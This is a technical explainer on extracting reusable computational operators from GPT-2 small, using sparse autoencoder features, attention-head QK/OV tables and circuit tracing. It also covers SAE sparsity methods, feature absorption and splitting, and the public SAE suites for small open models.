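# Extracting reusable computational primitives from a small language model with sparse autoencoder features and attention-head circuits

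## What the pipeline is meant to produce, and the parts of a transformer it uses

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the model's weights automatically, and nobody writes down the steps the model uses to reach a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps from the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. One step that researchers have recovered in detail is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. For example, the name "Dursley" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* takes up more than one token. Once the name has appeared, a model with this step can predict the rest of it from its first token.

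In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) traced the step to a few components of a two-layer toy transformer and named them induction heads. To test the idea, they fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that the ordinary statistics of language couldn't help. The heads still attended to the right places. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, these heads attend to the first token of the text and add almost nothing.

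Those findings are enough to fill in a catalogue entry, which would list the step's name, the components that carry it out, the condition (the current token has appeared before), the effect, what happens when the condition fails, and the evidence. An operator, or primitive, is a repeatable input-to-output step that applies under specified conditions and that researchers can attribute to identified parts of a model. An operator library is a catalogue of such entries. Part of the induction entry already exists for GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a list of heads from earlier work on one grammatical task. The list includes four induction heads in layers 5 and 6 and two supporting heads in layers 2 and 4.

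Extracting an operator means deriving such an entry from the weights and activations, preferably without having to guess the step first. Listing it for reuse is a bigger claim, because the same entry then has to explain what the model does on other tasks too. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) call it a fundamental question how far language models implement reusable functions that combine into more complex ones. GPT-2 small shows a hint of such reuse. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranked the model's components by their importance for three pronoun tasks and found none of the supposed pronoun heads in the top ten. The important components came from mechanisms for other tasks, such as subject-verb agreement. Ablating the agreement mechanism (removing its contribution) reduced performance on the pronoun tasks more than on agreement.

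That result also explains why anyone editing a model would want a library, because they need to know what else depends on the part they are about to change. Auditors could use one to check which operators are at work when a model fails. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) takes a small step towards this by using the features active inside GPT-2 small to predict whether it will answer a grammatical question correctly. A feature is a direction in the activations that is active on a recognisable kind of input. If the conditions attached to an operator are right, they should also predict behaviour on text that nobody has tried. An explanation does not guarantee any of these uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that even a mechanism confirmed by experiment does not automatically allow reliable control of the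 behaviour.

### The residual stream, heads and MLPs

At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for that token at the model's input. Each layer then reads the stream and adds to it twice, first through its attention heads and then through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

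$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h'_k$ is the stream once the attention heads of layer $k$ have added their part. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that analysts mostly fold into the neighbouring weights. Because the stream is a sum, they can ask how much each component contributed to a prediction, or take one term away and see what changes.

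Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and every head works independently and adds its own output to the stream. If $x_i$ is the vector that a head reads at position $i$, its attention weights and its output at position $t$ are

$$a_{t,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta x_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_O W_V\, x_i$$

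The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The four learned matrices appear only in two products. $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK map, which scores how strongly the current position should attend to each earlier one. $W_O W_V$ is the OV map, which turns the vector at an attended position into what the head adds at the current position.

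Where a head attends is separable from what it copies. Elhage and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which the attention weights are recorded on one run and held fixed on a second, which makes the head's output a linear function of the vectors it reads. This separation can cause errors. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because its QK map links "keep" to "in" and "at" while its OV map separately links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". They found many such errors in the weights of one-layer models. A library entry that listed only the two sensible phrases would describe the head wrongly.

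An MLP works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

$W_1$ expands the stream into a wider layer of neurons, $\sigma$ applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the stream. $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets. MLPs transform what is already at a position, and they seem to recall many of the model's facts. They also hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, which limits how much a library built from attention heads alone could cover.

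Induction needs two heads in different layers. At each position, the first head attends to the previous token and writes information about it into the residual stream. The second head's QK map compares the current token with the information written at earlier positions. The best match is the position just after the current token's earlier occurrence, and the OV map copies the token found there, which raises its score as the next prediction. Researchers call a subset of components and connections like this one a circuit when they claim that it produces a given behaviour.

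### Why the pipeline uses features, and why features are not operators

A single neuron is often a poor unit for describing what a model represents, because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. In GPT-2 small it has 768 dimensions, and an MLP layer typically has four times that many neurons, so about 48 neurons per dimension have written to the stream by the last layer.

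If the superposition hypothesis is right, the meaningful directions will not line up with neurons, so finding them takes a separate method. The most common is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and SAEs can find interpretable features even without it.

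A feature records what the model represents at some position, but not what the model then does with that information. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that handles the word "speaks". A feature for Canadian cities earlier in the text might raise the chance of "English" as the next word, while a feature for Montreal lowers it. Both features represent a city, and the difference in their effects lies in the head's weights. An operator has to include that difference.

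### The stages

The pipeline has six stages, and each one passes its output to the next.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain features | Activations from one or more points in the model, recorded over a large body of text | A dictionary of features, and which of them are active at each token |
| Describe heads | The features, and each head's QK and OV maps | Which features draw the head's attention, and what it writes when it attends to them |
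| Join into circuits | Features, head descriptions, MLPs, and prompts that show a behaviour | A graph of the parts that produce the behaviour |
| Group and name | Circuits from many prompts or tasks | Candidate operators, with their components and conditions |
| Test reuse | An operator, and tasks that played no part in finding it | Evidence on whether the same parts do the same step there |
| Test faithfulness | An operator's description, and the full model | A measure of how well the description reproduces the model's behaviour, including under intervention |

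Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the field's usual routine as a cycle of decomposition, description and validation, in which researchers go back and change the parts or the assumptions when validation fails. Even a description that matches the model closely on one task may have no application anywhere else.

Nearly all of this is easier on a small model. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and is years behind current systems, but researchers can read and replace its activations during a run with the open-source library TransformerLens, and pretrained SAEs for it are public. The SAE used in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* has 24,576 features for layer 8, many of them already catalogued online. Even for a model this small, a dictionary of that size means about 600 million possible pairs of features to compare for each of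 the 144 heads.

GPT-2 small also has several circuits that earlier researchers worked out by hand, so a new method can start by trying to find them again. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ran this kind of check on 16 attention heads with roles known from the literature. Labels from grammar, such as parts of speech, recovered 3 of them, while four labels for where a head attends, such as "previous token" or "induction target", recovered 13. The check is cheap and can catch a bad set of labels before anyone spends money on a full extraction. It doesn't show whether an operator found in GPT-2 small also exists in a much larger model.

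### The nearest published attempts

There appears to be no published work that takes one small model through all six stages, so the pipeline described here is assembled from separately published parts. Friedman and colleagues come closest to its first half. They trained an SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and took the features entering each head from existing SAEs. Then they computed two numbers from the weights:

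$$\text{attn-score}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k, \qquad \text{value-score}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

Here $d_q$ is a feature at the current position, $d_k$ a feature at an earlier one, and $u$ the output feature to explain. A high attention score and a high value score together give a rule of the form "if $k$ came earlier and $q$ is here now, $u$ becomes active". For instance, one first-layer feature is largely explained by "If" followed later by "then". A high attention score with a negative value score gives an absence rule, in which the earlier feature suppresses the output. To stay manageable, the search covers only the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and pairs each with 100 current features, giving 10,000 candidates per output feature.

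They tested the rules on 100 features from each head by checking whether the rules could predict if a feature was active. About 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still described them less well. Absence rules were common, even in the first layer, though the paper gives their share as over a fourth in one place and over a third in another. The test was fairly easy because the positive examples were the 100 texts on which each feature was most active, and the negative examples were texts on which it was not active at all. This left out weak activations, where a rule is more likely to be wrong. The rules also leave out the MLPs, so they are incomplete for any layer after the first.

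Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, built something closer to a library, with one Python program for each of 1,664 heads in four models, including GPT-2 small. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 summaries of where each head attends and had it write programs that reproduce the pattern from the text alone. The whole set cost about $150. For 95.8 per cent of GPT-2's heads, the best match was a program written for another head. This could mean that a few routines recur throughout the model, or it could reflect the many heads that mostly attend to the first token, since one program will fit all of them.

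The programs can be tested directly by substituting them for the heads while the model runs. In GPT-2 small, replacing heads with programs hurt the prediction of simple stories less than deleting the same heads did. On question-answering benchmarks, though, replacement and deletion gave nearly the same results until about half the heads had been replaced or deleted. A good benchmark score after replacement is therefore weak evidence for a program unless deletion does clearly worse. The programs also reproduce only a head's attention pattern. They leave its OV map unchanged and don't use SAE features.

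Most work on the later stages starts from other materials. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each prompt and clusters the circuits into families, with a representative circuit for each family. *ADAG* (2026) automates the tracing, grouping and naming of circuits, and ran the whole sequence on questions about state capitals. *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models* clusters activations, without using SAEs, to look for reusable steps in reasoning problems such as route planning.

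Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, made by a team at Fudan University. The graphs include both interpretable attention units and MLP features. The cleanest programs so far come from much simpler networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovered short programs from transformers that were each trained on one synthetic task. It left testing whether language models contain similar modular sub-programs to future research.

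## Obtaining features with sparse autoencoders

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector and gives every feature in the dictionary a number, which is zero for nearly all of them. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results. For an activation $x$ and a dictionary of $M$ features,

$$f(x)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

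Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction, a vector of length one. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is the function that sets most of the numbers to zero. The reconstruction is $\hat{x}$, and the reconstruction error is $x-\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to minimise

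$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared size of the error. $S$ is a penalty on active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

The dictionary has far more directions than $x$ has dimensions, so many combinations of directions could rebuild the same activation. The penalty favours those that use few features. Finding the sparsest combination is computationally intractable in general. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took this as a reason to keep the encoder simple, arguing in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a stronger search might find features the model itself cannot read. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

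### Three ways to enforce sparsity

Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU for $\sigma$, which sets negative numbers to zero, and the L1 penalty $S=\sum_i f_i$. This penalty grows with the size of the activations as well as their number. If a single feature is active and its true value is $a$, the loss is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$. The SAE's estimate is therefore too low, an effect called shrinkage.

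*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) measured shrinkage by keeping the directions and the set of active features fixed and re-optimizing the features' values. In ReLU SAEs, the values went up on average. A feature's value scales whatever a head copies from it, so a library built on shrunken values would understate the strength of its operators.

Their alternative, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty and showed no shrinkage in the same test. However, every token gets exactly $k$ features, whether it is a comma or a rare chemical name, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal.

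JumpReLU lets the number vary. In *Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), each feature has its own threshold $\theta_i$. If $z_i$ is the encoder's number for feature $i$ before $\sigma$, then

$$f_i=\begin{cases}z_i & \text{if } z_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S=\text{the number of active features}$$

This count is called L0. Because it changes only in jumps, an ordinary gradient doesn't show which way to move a threshold, so training uses an approximate gradient.

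Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their method gave better reconstructions than TopK at the same sparsity on the model Gemma 2 9B, while Gao and colleagues found their own method, TopK, best overall in a comparison that included a threshold method similar to Rajamanoharan's. The number of active features may matter more than the choice between the two methods. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that when more features were active, each was harder to explain by a simple pattern of tokens, but removing one disturbed fewer of the model's outputs. Both trends no longer held once the number of active features approached the 768 dimensions of the stream.

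### Where to attach the SAE

An SAE can take its activations from any of several points in a layer, and the choice limits the later analysis. An SAE on the residual stream describes what the next heads and MLPs will read, so its features are the ones to put through a QK or OV map. But a residual-stream feature doesn't show which component wrote it. The same information can also stay in the stream for many layers, so some of the 294,912 features in twelve separate dictionaries for GPT-2 small will be near-copies from neighbouring layers.

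An SAE on the attention output captures only what the heads of one layer have moved to the current position. In the technical paper for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the SAE is applied to the heads' concatenated outputs, before the final matrix $W_O$ combines them. Each feature's direction then has a separate block of numbers for each head, which shows which heads contribute to the feature. An SAE on the MLP output shows what the MLP has added to the residual stream, but not how the MLP computed it from its input. Transcoders, which are discussed with circuits, address that.

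SAEs at the three sites leave about the same share of the activations' variance unexplained. But when McDougall and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model, the residual-stream SAEs damaged its predictions more than the other two kinds. A likely reason is that replacing the stream passes the combined output of all earlier layers through one SAE, while replacing an attention or MLP output leaves the rest of the stream intact. A lower loss at the attention output therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary is better. A library of operators probably needs residual-stream features to describe what a head reads and attention-output features to describe what it writes.

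### GPT-2 small as a worked case

Joseph Bloom (2024) released one SAE for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each SAE expands the 768 dimensions of the residual stream 32-fold to 24,576 features, and uses a ReLU with an L1 penalty. Training on 300 million tokens of web text took about three hours. One feature in layer 2 is active on the word "President" and raises the probability of presidents' first names. A feature in layer 5 is active on short phrases of thanks or apology.

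| Layer | Variance explained | Active features per token | Features ever active | Prediction loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12.2 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 25.8 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 49.7 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71.1 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.1% | 53.8 | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59.2 | 100% | 3.57 |
| Unmodified model | | | | 3.3 |

Even at layer 9, where the number of active features peaks, fewer than 0.3 per cent of the dictionary is active on a typical token. The pressure towards sparsity is weaker in later layers because Bloom used the same $\lambda$ for every layer and activations grow with depth. The squared error grows with the square of their size, while the L1 penalty grows only linearly. The sixfold difference in active features between layers 0 and 9 therefore doesn't mean that layer 9 represents six times as many things.

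About a fifth of the features in the first layer never activated. Such dead features are a common problem, and Gao and colleagues found that they made up as much as 90 per cent of the dictionary in larger SAEs trained without countermeasures. Bloom used a technique meant to revive dead features, but found a bug in his implementation after publishing. He still judged the SAEs to be quite good.

The last column gives the prediction loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. Each figure comes from replacing the activations at only one layer. A rise from 3.3 to 3.45 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 14 per cent, and at layer 11 it falls by about 24 per cent. These percentages are rough because Bloom rounded the baseline loss to one decimal place.

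### What a small rise in loss can hide

Papers often report the share of the loss that an SAE recovers, compared with setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

Setting the whole residual stream to zero increases the model's loss so much that the denominator of the loss-recovered score is very large, and almost any SAE scores high. If zeroing left GPT-2 small assigning equal probability to each of its roughly 50,000 tokens, the loss would be about 10.8, and the layer 11 SAE, the worst of the twelve by loss, would still score 96 per cent.

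Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, based on how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2 per cent on the recovery measure when they inserted it into GPT-4, but the resulting loss was about what they would expect from a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

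The two numbers differ so much because of the shape of scaling curves. As training compute $C$ grows, loss falls roughly as

$$L(C)=E+a\,C^{-b}$$

where $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to a family of models. The early reductions in loss are cheap, because a model can get them from common words and phrases, and the later ones cost far more compute. Solving for $C$ gives the share of the original compute that the damaged model is worth:

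$$\frac{C_{\text{SAE}}}{C_{\text{model}}}=\left(\frac{L_{\text{model}}-E}{L_{\text{SAE}}-E}\right)^{1/b}$$

A small $b$ makes the exponent large. With $b=0.05$ and no floor, a rise in loss from 3.3 to 3.45 would leave GPT-2 small with the equivalent of about 41 per cent of its compute, and a rise to 3.57 about 21 per cent. These constants are illustrative, and Bloom doesn't report such a conversion. The conversion is also hard to do well, because it needs a reliable scaling curve for the model.

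The dictionary can still be useful despite this loss. The loss is an average over all text, so it can't show which abilities the model has lost, and a dictionary that handles rare facts badly may still have good features for induction. Anyone using an SAE to study a particular operator should therefore measure the damage on the tasks where that operator is supposed to work. The pipeline needs features at several layers, and inserting several SAEs at once is likely to do more damage than inserting one.

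### What the error does inside the model

The parts of the model that come after an SAE read the whole activation, including whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. With $\varepsilon$ for the reconstruction error and $W_{QK}$ for the QK map, a head's unscaled score between positions $t$ and $i$ splits into four parts:

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_i=\hat{x}_t^\top W_{QK}\,\hat{x}_i+\hat{x}_t^\top W_{QK}\,\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_t^\top W_{QK}\,\hat{x}_i+\varepsilon_t^\top W_{QK}\,\varepsilon_i$$

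Apart from the constant offset, only the first part is a sum over pairs of features. A list of feature pairs that draw a head's attention therefore omits the other three parts, and the softmax can magnify their effect, since adding 0.7 to a position's scaled score doubles its attention weight relative to the other positions. The OV map also acts on the error, so part of what a head copies doesn't correspond to any feature in the dictionary.

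Researchers often add the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) did this whenever they inserted an SAE, which kept the model's output the same and let them remove one feature at a time. This makes for a clean experiment, but a circuit tested this way may reproduce the model's behaviour partly because the error remains, so a library entry should record how much of the effect depends on it.

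The size of an SAE's error is a poor guide to its effect on the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues compared SAEs with equal squared error and found that TopK SAEs harmed the predictions less than other types, so some of what an SAE loses evidently matters more than the rest. McDougall and colleagues therefore briefly trained a few of their SAEs further, with a loss that also penalises changes in the model's predictions.

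There is less evidence about what the error contains. Some of it consists of features that a larger dictionary would have found. Gao and colleagues also found that adding a constant term made their curves of error against dictionary size fit much better, which suggests that some error would remain however large the dictionary. They thought this remaining error might be unstructured noise or some other structure in the activations. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who found that part of the error could not be decomposed linearly. McDougall and colleagues still list how much an SAE misses, and how much that matters in practice, as an open problem.

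Training choices can also make SAEs less accurate at positions that matter for attention. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, the Qwen Team discarded extremely large activations to keep training stable. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, these came mostly from the first token of a text. Induction heads also attend to that token when they have nothing to copy, so these SAEs could be least reliable at a position where many heads attend by default.

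### Feature splitting and duplicate entries

Bricken and colleagues noticed that one feature can become several when the dictionary is larger, which they called feature splitting. With 512 features, one covered base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three did, and with 16,384, many more did.

One of the three features responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found ordinary text. The letter and digit features predicted almost the same next tokens, but the digit feature gave much less weight to another digit, probably because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.

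A library built from the larger dictionary could therefore contain three entries for "continue a base64 string", two of them nearly identical, while one built from the smaller dictionary would have one. The number of operators in a library thus depends partly on the dictionary size. Merging the entries would remove the duplication but also hide the difference in how the model treats digits. A builder also cannot rely on a strict hierarchy of features to decide what to merge, because features that split in a larger dictionary can also recombine with others.

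Feature splitting can be detected when labels exist for the broader concept. Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise tokens starting with L from the activation of one SAE feature, and then from two. In the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, adding the second feature improved the result sharply because one feature covered lowercase "l" and the other capital "L". This method works for spelling, where the right answers are known, but most operators will involve concepts that nobody has labelled.

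### Feature absorption and silent exceptions

Absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect tokens beginning with S. It was active on most of them but inactive on "short", even though the model could spell that word. A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the word's first letter, but removing it had no significant effect if they had already taken the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

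The sparsity penalty causes this. The token "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" needs both to be active on that token. If the two feature directions are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, the L1 penalty is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers the penalty by merging "starts with S" into the feature for "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" feature inactive on that token.

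Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features with known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second feature could occur only together with the first, the SAE's version of the first did not activate whenever the second was present. They then found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser ones. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature has clearly replaced it.

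In a library, this creates an entry with undocumented exceptions. An operator that applies "when the token starts with S" would appear to skip "short", although the model makes no such exception. Changing the sparsity doesn't solve the problem, because the sparser SAEs tended to miss relevant tokens and the denser ones tended to activate on irrelevant ones.

Absorption can also cause errors in methods that score features from the weights alone, as Friedman and colleagues' rules do. The "short" feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general feature, so a ranking of directions could easily omit it. But its activation on "short" was about five times as large, so it contributed roughly as much of that direction to the stream. A builder can look for such cases by testing each condition on examples where the feature is silent but ought to be active.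 The usual practice of reading the texts on which a feature is most active will not reveal them.

### SAE suites for small open models

Few projects need to train SAEs from scratch. The table gives the main options among small models, including the 2024 suites for comparison.

| Suite | Small models covered | Where the SAEs attach | Sparsity method | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's release, 2024 | GPT-2 small | Residual stream, 12 layers | ReLU with L1 | 24,576 |
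| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream and other sites | JumpReLU | About 16,000 or 65,000 for the residual-stream SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B and 4B | Residual stream, attention output and MLP output, every layer | JumpReLU | About 16,000 or 262,000, with more sizes at four layers |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B | Residual stream, every layer | TopK, with 50 or 100 active | About 32,000 |

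Gao and colleagues also released TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small, which makes it possible to compare two sparsity methods on the same model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), released in December, also covers Gemma 3 models of 12 and 27 billion parameters. Every SAE has versions for the base and chat-tuned models. Some were also trained from different random seeds, which helps check whether a feature is an accident of training. According to the post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team trained the SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, which makes smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one rebuild the activations on their own. A general feature such as "starts with S" then has to work without the specific ones, and earlier research had found that this reduces absorption. McDougall and colleagues still list the loss's effect on feature splitting as an open question.

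The same team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it hopes the suite will be useful to others. Alibaba, by contrast, presents its SAEs as tools for developing models. Its Qwen-Scope suite covers seven models and, according to Alibaba Cloud, was trained on half a billion tokens sampled from the models' own pretraining text. Readers can browse features for Qwen3.5-2B on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page.

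For a more recent model than GPT-2 small, Gemma 3 270M or 1B is the better starting point because its SAE suite covers the inputs and outputs of each layer's attention heads. A team using Qwen-Scope would have to train its own SAEs on the attention outputs.

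## Describing what attention heads do to features

With a dictionary of features on each side of an attention layer, a builder can rewrite every head as two tables. The OV table lists how much of each output feature the head writes for each unit of an input feature on the token it attends to. The QK table gives a score to every pair of features, with one feature at the current position and the other at an earlier one. For a single head,

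$$\text{OV}(j\to m)=e_m^\top W_O W_V\,d_j,\qquad \text{QK}(q,k)=\frac{d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,d_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The QK entry is the attention score from Friedman and colleagues' rules, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. As in those rules, $d_j$, $d_q$ and $d_k$ are the directions of features that the head reads. The vector $e_m$ is the direction that a later SAE's encoder uses to detect feature $m$, so the OV entry estimates how much the head raises that feature's activation. Some researchers instead use the feature's own direction $d_m$, which measures how much of the head's output lies along $d_m$. The two numbers can differ because the directions in a large dictionary overlap.

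Applying the tables to a text means multiplying their entries by the features' activations. If $s_{t,i}$ is the head's score between positions $t$ and $i$, and $c_m(t)$ is the amount of feature $m$ that it writes at position $t$, then

$$s_{t,i}\approx\sum_{q,k}f_q(x_t)\,f_k(x_i)\,\text{QK}(q,k),\qquad c_m(t)\approx\sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}\sum_j f_j(x_i)\,\text{OV}(j\to m)$$

Both formulas are approximate because they leave out the reconstruction error and the constant offsets.

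Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head can attend to only two tokens, and that feature A is active at strength 3 on one and inactive on the other. The OV table has an entry of 2 from A to B, so each unit of A becomes two units of B. The attention scores are 4 for the token with A and 0 for the other. The softmax gives the token with A a weight of $e^4/(e^4+e^0)\approx 0.98$, so the head writes about $0.98\times 3\times 2\approx 5.9$ units of B.

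Adding another token that also scores 4 but has no A lowers the weight on the original token to just under 0.5. The head then writes only about 3 units of B, although A's activation and both tables are unchanged. An OV entry therefore gives the effect per unit of attention, so a library that lists it also has to describe what else the head might attend to.

A can also influence its own attention weight. In the two-token example, the score of 4 could come entirely from a pairing between A and one feature at the current position. Halving A's strength to 1.5 would then lower the score to 2 and the weight to 0.88. The head would write about 2.6 units of B, less than half of the original 5.9.

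GPT-2 small adds information about position to the residual stream at the start, so particular positions can appear as features in the tables. Friedman and colleagues found features for positions 69 and 81 among the top query features for one first-layer output. Models such as Gemma instead use rotary position embeddings, which change the QK map according to the distance between two tokens, so a pair of features has a different score at each distance.

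### Why OV tables are easier to read than QK tables

An informal analysis of layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B built both tables from the weights and the 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs, without running the model. In one head's OV table, a feature for scientific research raises a feature for completed actions, which fits the way scientists write up their results. A feature for constants in equations lowers a feature for social equity, perhaps because both topics use the word "equal".

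The same head's QK table is much harder to interpret. Many of its largest entries pair a feature for lists and sequences with an unrelated one, such as a feature for halls of fame. In another head, the largest positive entries mostly pair a feature with itself, which suggests little beyond the head attending to text similar to the current token.

This comparison is rough because a language model wrote the feature labels, many of which are poor, and because the calculation left out the layer's MLP and the rotary embeddings. The largest OV entry in the first head links the word "little" to mathematical equations for no obvious reason.

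There is still good reason to expect the difference, because an OV entry has an effect on its own once the head attends to a token, while a QK entry is one term in a long sum. The softmax compares that sum with the sums for the other positions, so anything that adds the same amount to every position's score cancels out. A pair of features can therefore have a high QK entry and no effect on attention if the earlier feature is equally active on every token.

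Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a similar contrast in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a passage of verse, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair in its QK map joined a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line to a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV map copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. A library could reuse its existing description of what induction heads write, but it would need a new condition for where this head attends.

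### Explaining attention on a single prompt

Looking only at the features active on a particular text is one way to make the QK table manageable. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Bloom's SAE has about 50 active features per token, so there are about 2,500 pairs for any two positions, compared with 600 million in the full table.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. They expanded each attention score into its pairs of features, plus terms for the offsets and the reconstruction error, and sorted the terms by size. To choose which heads to inspect, they first calculated how much each head contributes to the link between a feature $j$ at an earlier position $i$ and a feature $m$ at the current position $t$ in the next layer:

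$$\text{loading}=f_j(x_i)\;f_m(x_t)\,\big(d_m^\top W_O W_V\,d_j\big)\;a_{t,i}$$

This is an OV entry multiplied by both features' activations and by the attention weight. Summing it over the heads in a layer gives the part of the link that passes through attention.

One of their prompts mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward had two kinds of interaction in their QK maps. One made them attend to names in general and the other to names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads, which had marked "Sally" as the word after "Aunt", connected a feature for first names to a feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

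Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", but only in the input to the selected heads' QK maps. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required intervening on 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because some heads normally compensate when others stop attending. A library that listed a single head for this step would omit the heads that compensate.

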